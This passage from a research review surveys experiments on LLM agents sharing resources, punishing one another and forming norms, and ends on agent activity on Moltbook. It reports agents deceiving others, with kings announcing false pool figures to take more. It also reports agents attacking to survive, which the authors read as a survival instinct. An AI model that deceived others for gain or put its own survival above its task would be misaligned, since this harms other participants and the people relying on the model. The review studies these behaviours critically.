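where r sets the speed of regrowth. The formula gives zero when the reserve is empty or full, and its maximum, rK/4, when the reserve is half full. With a capacity of 60, the researchers chose values of r that made this maximum 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours. The group's need stayed at 11, so the first two settings could meet it and the last two could not.

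When regrowth could cover the need, all three models kept the reserve very close to half full or higher. In both scarce settings, all three drew it down well below half. In the scarcer one, they drained it almost completely within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs.

This outcome was avoidable. In the scarcest setting, the shortfall was 1.83 kilowatt-hours per round, less than 5 percent of the 40 kilowatt-hours the four agents used each night. The researchers confirmed with a computer search that one policy, applied by all four agents, could serve the group well and maintain the reserve.

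They then calculated what purely selfish players would do if they gave each round slightly less weight than the one before. With a factor of 0.95 per round, service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60 percent as much as service now, and selfish players preserve the reserve. With 0.90, it counts for about 35 percent, and they drain the reserve roughly as far as the language models did. Selfishness therefore explains the failure only if the agents also gave later rounds little weight.

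Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim to have measured how patient the models are, because poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth would produce the same behavior. The prompt may also be partly responsible. It warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone, but it also told each agent to limit reductions in its own demand, when small reductions were what the group needed.

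More reasoning did not reliably help. In the scarcest setting, the reserve's average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46 to 10 percent when Gemini used high reasoning effort, but GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.3 did no better with high effort than with low. Other experiments have found reasoning models more inclined to free-ride, meaning to benefit from a shared good without contributing.

In both Rehm's fishery and the energy experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini preserves a resource that can meet everyone's needs and exhausts one that cannot. A test with enough for everyone, such as the standard fishery, may therefore reveal little about what the same agents will do when they have to give something up.

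### One agent with more power

GovSim gives every agent the same rights. Borah's simulation, SovSim, changes this in three steps. A boss chooses after the three other agents and sees what they took, but has the same limit of $30 per round. A king also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the third version, the king first announces how much is in the pool, and the others have no other source for this figure. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds:

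| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah tested five more models. Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 35 percent lower with a boss than among equals, 73 percent lower with a king, and 87 percent lower with a king who announced the pool. Newer models did not consistently do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash matched GPT-4o's perfect score with an ordinary king, but GPT-5 groups lost the pool within about four rounds.

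These failures look more like selfishness than the early collapses in GovSim do. Most of the models could calculate a sustainable share, and across the eleven models, the pool ran out sooner the more the dominant agent took. Even restraint could be self-interested, since in the surviving runs that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round, then took a large share when there were no later rounds to save the pool for.

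Kings also used their control of information, announcing a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models in which Borah examined this. In most models, kings usually announced a figure that was too low, which would lead the others to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o's kings gave a false figure in every round, although their groups lasted longer than most.

To check whether the word "king" was responsible, Borah reran the ordinary king game with neutral labels such as "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini groups still collapsed almost immediately and GPT-4o groups still lasted twelve rounds, so the king's powers seem to produce the behavior in these two models. Borah did not run the same check on the boss game, though it would be just as useful there. With a boss, GPT-4o-mini groups went from always surviving to never surviving, even though the boss could take no more than before. The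 order of play, the view of the others' choices and the word "boss" could each have contributed.

### What agents believe about each other and the world

Even a relationship that exists only in the prompt can influence how agents share. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of relationships to GovSim that were not based on any past interaction between the agents. The prompt described how favorably each pair of agents regarded each other, how far they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals.

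Groups of three generally managed the lake better when all these relationships were positive than when all were negative. The difference was clear in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relationship, and both exceptions involved Qwen3-32B. But positive relationships did not always lead to better results than a prompt that left relationships out. They made little difference to groups of five GPT-4.1 agents, helped Llama 3.3 70B in several arrangements, and helped GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B in some arrangements but hurt them in others. Telling agents that their relationships were neutral also led to different results from not mentioning relationships.

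Ordinary instructions often imply a relationship between agents, for example by making one the reviewer of another's work. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that such details can affect how agents treat a shared resource, even if the instructions never mention the resource. This makes it harder to predict how deployed agents will share one.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, misled agents about the resource they shared. The agents build up industry and armies, attack their neighbors, and all lose if they use up a shared biosphere. The researchers told them that green industry makes the biosphere grow back, but it only slows the damage, and nothing in the game restores what the agents have used.

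The main comparisons varied what agents could learn about one another and about the biosphere, so they don't isolate the effect of the false belief. When agents could observe their neighbors, they attacked more often, but more of the biosphere survived and more agents coexisted. When agents had to declare their next attack in advance, extinction became less likely, although fighting continued. Even without permission to lie, agents sometimes didn't do what they had declared. Bhandary and colleagues count this as deception, though some agents may have changed their plans.

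Despite the false belief, agents with accurate information about how much of the biosphere was left used it up more slowly, and their actions matched their declarations more often.

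## Experiments on cooperation, punishment and the formation of norms

In most of the fishing experiments, agents could complain about a member that took too much but could not punish it. Human groups often sustain norms of cooperation by rewarding members who follow them and punishing those who don't. Several researchers have therefore let agents withhold help from one another or pay to punish one another.

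### Generosity over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game. Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round the program pairs them at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up. The recipient gets twice that amount. Partners never meet again, so nobody can repay a gift directly. But the donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what that recipient's partner gave in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. A generous agent may so receive more from strangers later, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity.

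If nobody gives anything, every agent still has 10 units after twelve rounds. If donors always give everything, the average is 30,720 units, because the group's total doubles in every round after the first.

The six richest agents then survive and six new ones replace the rest. Each agent follows a one-sentence strategy that it wrote itself, and the new agents write theirs after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This continues for ten generations. Because agents compete for survival within their own group, an agent that keeps everything while the others give will do well unless donors give less to agents that have given little.

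Vallinder and Hughes tested three models, running five populations for each, with every agent in a population using the same model. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations grew wealthier for a while, then their wealth fell sharply. The agents' written strategies also changed. One Claude agent in the first generation opened with a donation of 40 percent. One in the tenth opened with 62 percent and gave less to anyone who had just donated under 24 percent. The corresponding GPT-4o agents opened with 20 percent in the first generation and 6 percent in the tenth.

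Two of Claude's five groups never became cooperative. In the first generation, agents in those two groups donated 44 and 47 percent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group won't become cooperative if its initial generosity is below some threshold. That is plausible, but even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two groups that failed were also the two that started out least generous.

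It is also unclear whether generosity rose because generous agents survived more often or because Claude tends to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rewriting could matter. Its 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve arithmetic problems. The program removes any agent that goes bankrupt, and the model creates a replacement by rewriting the prompt of a successful one. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a comparison without any payments, where the program removed and copied agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. That rise was about half the size of the first, though with only ten runs it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The donor game has no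 such comparison, so some of the increase in Claude's generosity may come from the rewriting.

### Paying to punish

In a second version of the donor game, a donor could spend some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did so in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. Claude agents ended up richer on average than without it, although they punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters, a handful of times across all five runs. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to encourage generosity, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain the difference.

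In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied punishment in a public goods game adapted from an experiment with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pot, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Every agent therefore gains by contributing nothing, although all do better if everyone contributes.

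Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups, each with its own pot. In one group, members can reward or punish each other after contributing. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the member punished. The researchers counted a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
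|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The five reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less than the four ordinary models. In the published explanations, an o1-mini agent calculates that giving nothing maximizes its own payoff, while a Llama agent states the aim of increasing the whole project's earnings.

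The researchers conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, but o1-mini and Llama differ in much more than reasoning. The three reasoning-effort settings of o3-mini allow a better comparison, and there the average contribution rose with effort. This evidence is also weak, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview.

In the high-effort groups, agents lost more tokens to punishment than they gained from cooperation. Their contributions earned each agent about 7.5 extra tokens per round, but the average payoff was 37 tokens, less than the 40 that agents would have received if nobody had contributed or punished.

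People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. A reward in this game costs the giver exactly what the recipient gains, so it neither adds to the group's wealth nor threatens anyone.

Other experiments suggest that punishment often doesn't affect agents the way it affects people. Bin Tareaf found that the option to punish, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest with the models that punished most, though falling contributions may also have provoked the punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents aimed more punishment at those who contributed more. People sometimes punish generous players too, usually in revenge for having been punished. The agents showed no sign of revenge, since the punishment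 an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it punished others in the next.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Punishment creates its own dilemma, because punishing a cheater leaves the punisher worse off but benefits the whole group. Each member would therefore rather leave the job to somebody else. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a solution he called a metanorm, under which the group also punishes members who let cheaters off.

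Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, looked for metanorms (norms of punishing those who fail to punish) among seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent either takes a test worth about 50 points or cheats for about 30 more. The program reveals who cheated, and the agents then take turns to speak. A speaker can give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. A metanorm would sustain punishment because, if agents regularly lost 90 points for failing to punish, they would lose less by giving up the 20.

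The prompt gave each agent levels of boldness and vengefulness, such as "5 out of 7". Groups high in both punished most, as expected given that the prompt called them vengeful. In two of the ten runs with such groups, almost everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished in return. The researchers call this a type of metanorm because the other agents judged that punishing cheaters disrupted the group's order. But it protected cheating, which makes it nearly the reverse of Axelrod's metanorm of punishing those who fail to punish cheaters. The paper's summary says that agents developed norms of Axelrod's kind, but the runs it describes contain no clear example.

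The experiment provides better evidence that similar groups can develop different customs. The researchers replaced the numerical traits with personality descriptions of about ten words and let successful personalities spread over 40 generations, with the model rephrasing them. In one of the five runs many agents still cheated, while in two others cheaters soon disappeared. However, each run began with its own random set of personalities, so the differences may have been there from the start.

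### How to test hundreds of agents

All of these groups were small because the model had to make every decision. The recorded tables that allowed large naming games would not help here because there are too many possible histories. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write a strategy in plain language before the game and then translate it into a short computer program. The program plays the game without calling the model again. A developer can also read the strategy and reject it before releasing an agent.

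The researchers requested 512 strategies for each combination of three models, three games and two attitudes, or 9,216 in total. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". The games were a public goods game, a common-pool resource game, and a collective risk game, in which the whole group benefits if at least half its members contribute. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

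The models wrote different strategies from the same instruction. In tests with groups of four, Claude's Collective strategies for the public goods game cooperated 68 percent of the time, GPT's 67 percent and Gemini's 39 percent. Yet the Gemini groups were the most robust in that game, even when every member was Selfish. Claude and GPT groups did badly once fewer than about 40 percent of their strategies were Collective, and all-Selfish GPT groups came close to the worst possible result.

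In the common-pool game, Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix. But with 64 players, even its all-Collective groups achieved only half of what was possible. Claude's and GPT's all-Collective groups did well at every size up to 256. A test with four agents would therefore have ranked the models wrongly for large groups.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. After every few games, a user looks at one other user and is more likely to copy that user's choice if the other earned more. The table gives the average outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100, the highest.

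| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 40% | 4 | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 18% | 23 | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91 | 56% | 15 | 19% |

The rules of this public goods game are part of the reason, because a player gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3 percent in a group of 64. Group size also affects who benefits from cooperation. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of Collective users, and other users will copy them because they earn more. A group of 64 will practically never be all Collective, so it will almost always include Selfish members who profit from the others.

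The result is more a warning about users who copy whatever strategy succeeds than evidence that models become selfish in groups. The researchers asked for the selfish strategies, and the players could not talk, build a reputation or punish anyone. Allowing these could change the outcome.

### When a shared pattern is a norm

High contributions can have causes other than a norm. Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge, in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a definition that refers only to behavior, so that it can apply to people, animals and programs alike. Under this definition, a pattern needs social maintenance to count as a norm. That means the agents can affect one another, each has a stake (something it acts as if it cares about), and others can reward or threaten that stake. The definition leads to three tests:

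1. **Regularity.** Do the agents' choices become more alike?
2. **Social maintenance.** If the researcher removes the agents' means of affecting each other's stakes, does the pattern disappear? A pattern that survives can still count if the same community maintained it earlier.
3. **Multiple outcomes.** If the researcher repeats the simulation under similar conditions, do different groups settle on different patterns?

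When all the animals in a dry region drink at the only water hole, their behavior meets the test of regularity but not the test of social maintenance, because it is due to the landscape alone.

High-speed trading fails only the last test, because every market with the same rules ends up in the same race for speed. Competing firms cut the round-trip signal time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a dedicated cable, then to 8.5 with microwave links. Each firm invests because its competitors do, so the pressure is social.

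Sharecropping in India comes closer to a norm. In a survey of more than 300 villages, almost everyone in a village divided the harvest between landowner and laborer in the same proportions, but the proportions differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

### The tests applied to agents

Anagnou and Salge classify the shared name in the 24-agent naming game as a norm because the agents come to agree on it, their partners can affect the points they earn, and different runs can end on different names. In populations large enough that chance no longer affects the outcome, repeated runs end on the same name, so it no longer counts as a norm.

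That change partly depends on what counts as similar conditions. A large GPT-4o population would keep the other word if it were already established, and real populations rarely start with empty memories. If two small groups settled on different words and then grew to 10,000 agents each, their customs would differ because of their histories, much as the villages' customs do. Anagnou and Salge nevertheless exclude outcomes that a population never reaches from similar starting points.

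This test also requires many runs. In one of the larger naming games, with 100 GPT-4o agents, 98.1 percent of runs ended on the same word. At that rate, there is about an 83 percent chance that ten runs will all end on that word, and a researcher who sees this will wrongly conclude that no other outcome was possible.

The conclusion about social maintenance is more doubtful, because nobody has tested it by removing the points from the original game. Tanaka's groups played a similar game without points and still agreed on a label. If Ashery's agents also agreed on a name without points, the points would not be what maintains it. The two prompts differ too much for Tanaka's result to settle this, but the experiment would be easy to run.

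The public goods results raise a similar doubt. GPT-4o-mini agents chose the group without punishment or rewards 41 percent of the time, and the published averages imply that they contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens in at least 60 percent of those cases. Much of their generosity evidently didn't depend on sanctions in the same round. However, the agents could move between groups, so experience with sanctions may have influenced them.

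Conformity tests on a single model fail more clearly. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge examine, the model reads a prompt listing wrong answers attributed to several other participants, then gives its own. It often abandons a correct answer it gave when asked alone. But the other participants are only lines of text, so they cannot respond to the model or affect anything it might care about.

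De Marzo's groups of 50 are harder to classify because the agents did influence one another, and some groups could settle on either opinion. By this definition the groups still had no norm, because no agent could reward or punish another for its opinion.

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue that a norm also requires shared expectations about what others do and what one ought to do. They had twelve agents running on small models play a public goods game in groups of four, and privately asked each agent for both expectations after every round. Over 20 rounds, answers about what one ought to contribute became more alike, but they remained further apart than answers about what others typically contribute.

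Asking the agents about their expectations changed their behavior. The program added each agent's answers to its next prompt, and average contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of ten, depending on the model. With people, researchers can often wait until the end of an experiment to ask. A language model has only its prompt and what it learned in training, so it is hard to tell whether an agent already had an expectation or formed one because it was asked. The behavioral tests are therefore easier to apply to agents, even if they leave out something that matters in human norms.

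### Norms built into agents and norms that arise among them

Developers can also give agents a norm directly. Some systems store explicit rules of conduct, and in others a second model checks each reply against social expectations. Training can have a similar effect, because a model that has learned to be polite will be polite in any group, whether or not the other members care about politeness.

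A pattern built into the model persists even when the agents can't influence each other. Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated regularity if the model learned it from text written by people. Those people once maintained the pattern among themselves, but the agents never have. A norm that arises among agents instead depends on how they react to each other, so it could collapse if new members don't enforce it.

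Many experiments mix traits set by the prompt with behavior the agents develop themselves. Horiguchi's agents worked out whom to punish, but their prompts had already made them vengeful. Muralidharan's prompts gave each agent a tendency to cooperate, from 0 to 1. Repeating both simulations without these traits would help show how much of the pattern remains.

### Who supplies the stakes

Anagnou and Salge's main objection to this research is that the experimenters supply the stakes. They tell agents in the donor game to finish with as many units as possible, and agents in the naming game to collect points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, but their prompt explains the payoffs and names the public goods game, which is probably in the models' training data. Economists already have theories of how players who want points will behave in such games. In Anagnou and Salge's view, the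 results show that models can sustain a norm when they have a reason to, but not which norms they would form from stakes inherited from training.

An agent that buys supplies for a firm might have instructions to get a good deal and also be inclined by its training to help the supplier's agent. It has no payoff table that specifies how much each should count. The customs that develop among thousands of such agents would depend on what their training leads them to treat as important.

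The objection is sound, but the experiments are still informative about training. In the donor game, groups of Claude agents and groups of GPT-4o agents had the same rules and the same goal but moved in opposite directions. The payoffs cannot explain that difference, so it must come from the models. It may reflect skill at the game rather than an inherited stake, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. Many deployed agents will also get explicit goals from their owners, so a supplied stake is realistic for them.

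Tests of single models give some evidence that they learned to respond to social stakes from human text. In Zhu's experiment, training to follow instructions reduced conformity, sharply in some models, which suggests that the tendency came from the earlier stage of training on human text. Bito and colleagues put models in an imaginary meeting and found that five of six conformed more when disagreement was socially risky, for example because ballots carried names or the others were colleagues they would keep working with. Such conformity could support a norm if the colleagues were real agents that could react.

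### Studies without payoffs

Two experiments come closer to what Anagnou and Salge want because they set no goal and award no points. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. In the classic problem, everyone wants to go to the bar, but nobody enjoys it when more than 60 percent of them go. The prompt described the bar and, for agents inside, whether it was comfortable or too crowded, but it included no instruction to go there.

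Most agents still went to the bar, and attendance settled slightly above the limit of 12 in all ten runs. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside that chose to stay put at a given step fell from 76.5 to 42.4 percent. When a library replaced the bar, agents went individually instead of gathering in groups first. This is good evidence that the model's own associations with bars and libraries affected the agents' behavior, since nothing else in the prompt could explain the difference.

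The evidence for a norm is much weaker. Late in one run, agents began adding hashtags such as "#collaboration" to their messages, and the researchers call them an emergent norm that kept agents in the crowded bar. But across the ten runs, agents had started to leave less often several steps before the first hashtag appeared, and no agent rewarded or punished another for using a hashtag. Attendance also settled near the same number in every run, so it fails the test of multiple outcomes.

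The model may also have recognized the problem, because the prompt named the El Farol Bar. Shortening the name to "Bar" made no fundamental difference, but the model may still have recognized the situation. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), a later study of the same problem, points out that Takata and colleagues did not compare the agents with mathematical baselines or vary the size of the model. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how much coordination is needed to explain the attendance figures.

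*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of creatures that gather food on a grid. Agents use energy when they move or wait, and they can share energy, reproduce, or attack and kill another agent to take its energy. The prompt includes the rule that agents die when they run out of energy, but no instruction to survive.

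In the harshest version, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 percent of trials, and both Gemini models in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. Adding a sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game lowered its attack rate to 17 percent.

Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was continuing a survival story until the new sentence changed the genre. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the published averages imply only six trials per condition. The drop from 83 to 17 percent would then be from five attacks out of six to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

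In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond deadly poison. GPT-4o and three smaller models complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. Refusal may indicate that an agent acts as if its survival matters. But an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure could also stop because it would fail the task.

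Both experiments leave some stakes in the prompt. "Not comfortable" and "you die" both imply that something bad has happened, and the model's training determines how strongly it responds to these words. The experiments are a reasonable way to look for inherited stakes, but neither tested whether the agents used those stakes to enforce anything. In the Sugarscape world, for instance, a researcher could check whether agents attack those that refuse to share, whether sharing stops when attacks become impossible, and whether some populations punish hoarding while others tolerate it. The researcher would have to judge by what agents do, because an agent may apologize after a punishment, promise to change, and then carry on as before.

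## Observation of agents on the social network Moltbook

In the experiments so far, researchers built the environment and chose the agents in it. Moltbook, a website that opened in late January 2026, instead has a deployed population of AI agents belonging to many different people. It works like the discussion forum Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, vote posts up or down, and comment on posts or other comments. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and claimed to be conscious, which made news around the world. Researchers have since tried to find out how much of this the agents did by themselves.

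### How agents join

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) describe how such an agent becomes a regular visitor:

1. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file that explains to the agent how to use the site.
2. The agent registers with a single request, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X.
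3. The file instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a checklist of recurring tasks that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default.
4. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads Moltbook's own checklist and works through it. It looks at the feed, may comment or post, and stops until the next visit.

The interval between visits was originally four hours, and Moltbook shortened it on February 5. Because agents download the checklist again on each visit, the site's operators can change what the whole population does by editing one file. The files also include encouragement to take part, such as "communities need participation to thrive". An agent's regular visits are therefore not evidence that it is inclined to socialize.

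### Eight months of posts and comments

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) provides the longest record, covering 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents from the site's launch to October 6. After the first weeks, the number of agents active each week fell by more than a factor of ten from a peak near 124,000, and by October only a few tens of new agents appeared each day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 percent of agents that had posted or commented at least five times in the first 40 days had already gone silent.

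De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These were only 0.8 percent of all posts, but they held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all comments.

The agents' remaining activity resembled that of a human forum in two ways. First, a few posts drew most of the comments. Posts with at least 100 comments made up 0.49 percent of posts and held about 62 percent of comments, although these figures may include some of the flooded threads.

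The second is the way attention fades. For each post, the researchers compared the number of comments N at time t with the number half an hour earlier, and averaged the growth over all posts:

γ(t) = ⟨N(t) / N(t − 30 minutes)⟩ − 1

On Moltbook, the average percentage growth in a post's comments declines roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age, as earlier research had found on Twitter. A post that goes from 16 comments to 20 in half an hour, for example, has grown by 25 percent. The fitted exponent is −1.23, so growth after ten hours is about a seventeenth of growth after one hour, compared with a tenth if the decline followed 1/t exactly.

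These similarities are weak evidence that agents behave like people, because very simple processes produce the same patterns. A feed that shows new posts first makes attention to older posts fade, whoever reads it. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied other deployed agents, which left notes for one another on a public wiki. A few pages also attracted many agents there. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a simulation in which agents either created a page or picked one at random from the last 100 edits, with no preference for good or popular pages.

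### Where Moltbook differs from human forums

On Reddit, a post's upvotes grow roughly in proportion to its number of comments. On Moltbook, upvotes grow with the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, contentious content or votes that stop arriving before comments do could explain the difference. None of them did, and the exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 in every part of the data.

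Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the checklist included commenting from the start but added upvoting only around March 1. This may explain why upvotes are scarce, but it doesn't explain the exponent relating upvotes to comments. If agents upvoted half as often in discussions of every size, ten times as many comments would still come with ten times as many upvotes. The cause must be something that changes as discussions grow, and nobody has identified it yet.

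Discussions on Moltbook also get wider without getting much deeper. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three levels and rarely more than seven. Depth grew only as the number of comments to the power 0.1, so discussions with four times as many comments were about 15 percent deeper. Most discussions are much smaller and tend to be completely flat. In the first 40 days, 85.6 percent of threads with comments had no replies to any comment. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), who released a dataset of the first 12 days in *The Moltbook Files*, also found that threads were flatter than Reddit's.

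### Whether agents change one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether taking part in Moltbook changes what an agent writes. To measure whether an agent's posts moved toward or away from other texts, they converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

To test whether votes influenced what agents wrote, the researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the high-scoring ones. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled among the posts. The real and shuffled results were nearly identical, and both centered on zero. The researchers also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with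 the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on than expected by chance.

The same study looked for leaders and found that a few agents received disproportionate attention on any given day, but which agents these were changed from day to day. When the researchers asked in posts which users were influential, the agents that replied did not agree on anyone and sometimes named accounts that did not exist.

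Li, Li and Zhou conclude that agents interact without influencing each other. A simpler explanation for the first result is that agents rarely saw their votes. The paper dates from February 19, and the site's checklist had no step for checking responses to one's own posts until about March 1. It is also unclear what the agents could remember, since Li, Li and Zhou say they had a memory but Zerhoudi and colleagues write that nothing persisted between sessions. An agent without a lasting memory might copy whatever is on the page and show no trace of it a day later. However, Brach and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did shift toward content that received upvotes.

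Communities can become distinct even if their individual members don't change. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 submolts for 100 days. Vocabularies grew further apart in 816 of the 861 pairs of submolts. Posts within the same submolt became significantly more alike in 12 submolts and significantly less alike in eight. Agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not grow more similar to one another. But newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the submolt they had joined, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen submolt. Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks against 3.4.

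The researchers infer that agents sort themselves into suitable communities and do not adapt to them. That may be right, but it is hard to distinguish sorting from adaptation using an agent's first post. Agents usually read part of the feed before they write. If they imitate what they have just read, their first posts will already look compatible, so some of the apparent sorting could be imitation.

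### Whether the conversation has substance

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days with typical activity on human platforms. In 91.4 percent of threads with comments, the post's author never commented, whereas Reddit authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 percent of their own threads. Only 3.3 percent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 percent among people. A program trained to recognize arguments detected no argumentative connection between 64.6 percent of comments and what they responded to, and it classified only 0.01 percent of comments as disagreement. The 64.6 percent figure may overstate how empty the comments are, since a friendly greeting would also count as unconnected, but the near absence of disagreement is harder to dismiss.

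The researchers then looked for the cause in archived copies of the site's instruction files. They identified six changes in the first 40 days and compared activity before and after each. The earliest, a limit on comments, had no visible effect. The other five are listed below.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90 to 32 percent |
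| February 8 | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the largest submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83 percent |
| February 25 | Puzzle before posts become visible, looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160 percent, and the share of spam nearly doubled |
| About March 1 | Redesigned checklist that discourages needless posting | Posts per day fell by 48 percent |

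These comparisons have no control group, and other things happened at the same time, such as four accounts flooding the site with comments on February 5. But the drop in first-day activity is so large and so closely tied to new agents that the limits almost certainly caused it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard constraints and ignore soft guidance. In their data, however, the strictness of an instruction seems to matter less than whether it appears in the checklist the agent is working through. The March checklist included the sentence "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", which is only a request, and the largest fall in posting followed. Agents largely ignored advice about upvoting while it was in a reference document. After it became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose, though only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

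The instruction files may also explain where agents post. Every example post in the archived instructions used the submolt "general", and 63.4 percent of all posts appeared there. Shared instructions would produce this pattern without any interaction between agents, though someone who saw only the posts might take it for a convention the agents had developed.

### Warnings about risky instructions

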